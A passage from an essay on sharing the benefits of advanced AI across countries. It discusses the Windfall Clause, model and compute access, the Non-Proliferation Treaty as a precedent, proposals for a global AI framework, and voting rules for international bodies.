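Money is the most flexible thing to share, because recipients can spend it on clinics or power lines if they need those more than AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. The rates rise in bands, as income tax rates do, and the bands depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

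| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.4 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $2.3 trillion in the third. That comes to about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

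Such a promise is cheap if a company makes it early. For a company that in 2019 saw a 1% chance of earning such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present value of the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their stated assumptions give about $1 billion. For a company that saw a 50% chance, the expected cost would be fifty times as high, so the promise becomes harder to obtain as AI improves.

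Governments could tax windfalls instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a tax usually benefits the country that collects it, whereas companies could send windfall payments anywhere, without anyone having to win an election first. Voluntary limits have a discouraging record, though. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that the company reportedly planned to drop this model to attract investors, and it did so that October.

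An international fund could instead buy shares in AI companies now and pay out the dividends. It would own its stake before the profits arrived, and the stake would probably grow in value as AI disrupted more people's jobs.

Access to models helps people sooner, provided they can get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. But about a third of people worldwide lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with digital infrastructure, which is useful with or without AI and carries little risk.

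To share computing power, states could pool chips in a common facility or subsidise cloud computing. A cloud provider can look for signs of a forbidden training run and cut off the customer, but it is much harder to check how a government uses chips it has been given. Sharing skills is safer, though the people trained may leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. Countries also need both chips and skills, so one with plenty of chips but few engineers would gain little.

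Markets may spread some of AI's benefits without help. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in most countries can download capable models for free, which weakens the case for subsidising ordinary AI. But low prices and free models do not help a country get a share of the profits, or access to the strongest systems if an agreement restricts them.

The objection that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities applies most to model weights and chips, which are hard to take back, and least to money. Remote access is a reasonable compromise because the provider can block misuse, but the provider can also threaten to cut off a country whose hospitals have come to rely on its models. Some proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) add penalties, similar to the import bans that Ho and colleagues suggest for uncertified countries. Dennis and colleagues point out that a powerful state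 could abuse such a system by restricting trade, then offering to relax the restrictions as a "benefit".

### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, all members agreed to support "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

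Members still argue over whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. Those powers can point to the reactors, medical equipment and training they have helped provide, and to the fall in the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Critics reply that they are modernising their remaining weapons and that the treaty set no date for disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

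The quarrel over technology began with India, which had refused to join the treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by restricting sales of sensitive equipment, which many poorer treaty members regarded as a breach of the promise to share. In 2008 the exporters made an exception for India, allowing it to buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had stayed out of the treaty and built a bomb.

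The treaty has still been a considerable success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Technology was probably only part of the reason, since Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection.

The bargain would be harder to carry out for AI. Inspectors can weigh a reactor's fuel and notice if some is missing, but the same general-purpose model might help a scientist design either a vaccine or a pathogen. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose disease or forecast harvests, would be easier to share safely. The states that promise to share could also avoid much of the nuclear quarrel by writing into the agreement how much they will share and by when.

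### When generosity is cheap

Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence could make the cost of sharing almost trivial. In their example, giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person has recently doubled about every 35 years, so this would normally take two centuries, but after superintelligence it might take only a few years. In a more extreme case, one rich state could give everybody on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. It would then matter enormously that the state gave something, but little whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

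Their other argument is that people who do not know who will win should want insurance, because extra money is worth less to someone who is already rich. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. A gamble with equal chances of multiplying income by 100 or leaving it unchanged is then worth only as much as a guaranteed tenfold increase, although it multiplies income by about 50 on average. Two rivals with equal chances of winning should therefore both prefer to share.

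This argument is stronger between the United States and China than for the rest of the world. Neither can be sure of building superintelligence first, so agreeing to share would insure each against losing the race. Kenya has almost no chance of being first, so a leading state that shares with Kenya is making a gift or paying for cooperation. The argument also weakens as a likely winner emerges.

Generosity is not guaranteed either, even when it is cheap. In 2024 nearly 700 million people were living on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty at the time. Giving each of them that amount would cost about $550 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of world output, and rich countries have not done it. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donors exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The average for the 31 was still about 0.37%, well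 above the 0.1% in Bostrom and colleagues' example. If governments kept giving 0.37% while their economies grew enormously, the amount of aid would become very large.

Rivalry between China and the United States may lead them to spend more on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits among its principles, and in 2024 the United States announced a $100 million partnership to widen access to AI in developing countries. That is about one and a half cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries, so competing for their support has not yet cost much.

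The objection that a winner would break its promises is harder to answer, because no court could make a superpower pay. Other states can partly protect themselves by insisting on payments from the start, or by owning shares and data centres before the outcome is known. States that supply essential chips or machines could also withhold them. None of this would restrain a winner that could manufacture everything itself and defeat any opponent. Sharing is therefore more dependable if AI's gains arrive gradually and no state gets far ahead. An agreed limit on the pace of AI development would make both conditions more likely.

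### Two plans for a global agreement

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. The plan, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is modelled on the UN climate convention. States would first agree on general principles, then negotiate detailed protocols one at a time. These protocols could widen access to AI, use it for global public goods such as vaccines, and distribute the income it generates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think states are more likely to keep promises to redistribute the gains if they make them before the gains arrive.

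The protocol they would negotiate first, however, is about safety. It sorts AI into four levels of risk, from systems that need no international rules to systems that nobody may build. At the levels between, some developers would need a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could build the more dangerous systems. The urgency is understandable, but a poor country that has already accepted limits has less to bargain with when talks on money begin. A later protocol can also take a long time. Governments brought the climate convention into force about three years after their first negotiating session, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005, 11 years after the convention did. It would be safer to start the first payments on the same day as the first limits.

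The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts more weight on development. The conference is based in Beijing, and Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the paper. It argues that poor countries cannot catch up alone, partly because relative to income the chips needed for AI cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as rich ones. Its main provisions are:

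- **Technology transfer:** a "controllable and secure" international system for sharing algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Finance:** special funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, and bonds that give countries debt relief if they meet targets for developing their AI capacity.
- **Skills:** long-term help with training, regulation and technical standards, in place of short projects.
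- **Unequal duties:** heavier obligations for technologically advanced states.

These ideas respond to what poorer states say they want, but the paper gives no sums and does not settle who would decide which technologies are too dangerous to transfer. It also criticises export controls, but American officials are likely to suspect that chips sent to a third country under such a scheme would end up serving Chinese companies. A workable version would probably have to start with cloud computing, which providers can monitor.

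### Who gets a vote

Poorer states also want a say in the rules. A UN body examined seven major non-UN agreements and statements on AI and found that only the G7 members, with about 9% of the world's people, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have a council make the political decisions, and the World Internet Conference favours a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, but neither plan includes a voting rule to give these countries a say.

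Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Governments of small countries value this equality, but states with only about 8% of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Debate is slow, and most resolutions are not binding. When the Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI over American opposition, the United States remained free to ignore the panel's work.

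Weighted votes give more influence to states that contribute more. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, works this way and can approve a loan quickly in a crisis. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Changing the weights is much slower. Governments agreed in 2010 to increase China's share, but the reform took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress had to approve it. The choice of weights would be even more contentious for AI. Votes based on computing power would let the United States and China dominate, while votes based on population would give India about four times as many as the United States.

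A body that gives great powers a veto can decide very quickly. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council demanded that it withdraw. But the Council can do nothing against a permanent member that objects, and other states had little part in choosing who holds a veto. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each have something close to a veto whatever its terms, because no limit would work if either stayed out.

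In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts and then make recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 discussing abortion, and in 2018 voters accepted their advice to remove the constitutional ban. A world assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen people would include about 180 from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. It could speak for the girl in Azerbaijan better than most governments could, but states would not have to follow its recommendations, and it would need months to reach them.

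No single rule is both quick and widely acceptable, so it makes sense to use different rules for different decisions. A small council could suspend a dangerous training run at once, provided the order lapsed after some weeks unless a larger body confirmed it. Decisions about money could require two majorities, one of states and one of population, as many decisions in the European Union do. The decision whether to build superintelligence at all deserves the widest consultation because it affects everyone.

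Bostrom and colleagues think the arrival of superintelligence may require global decisions much faster than states normally negotiate treaties. They mention an alternative, which is to slow development enough for slower procedures to work. If AI systems improve greatly within a few months, a handful of officials and executives will make the important choices because nobody else can act in time. A slower pace would give the other 190 states a chance to take part.
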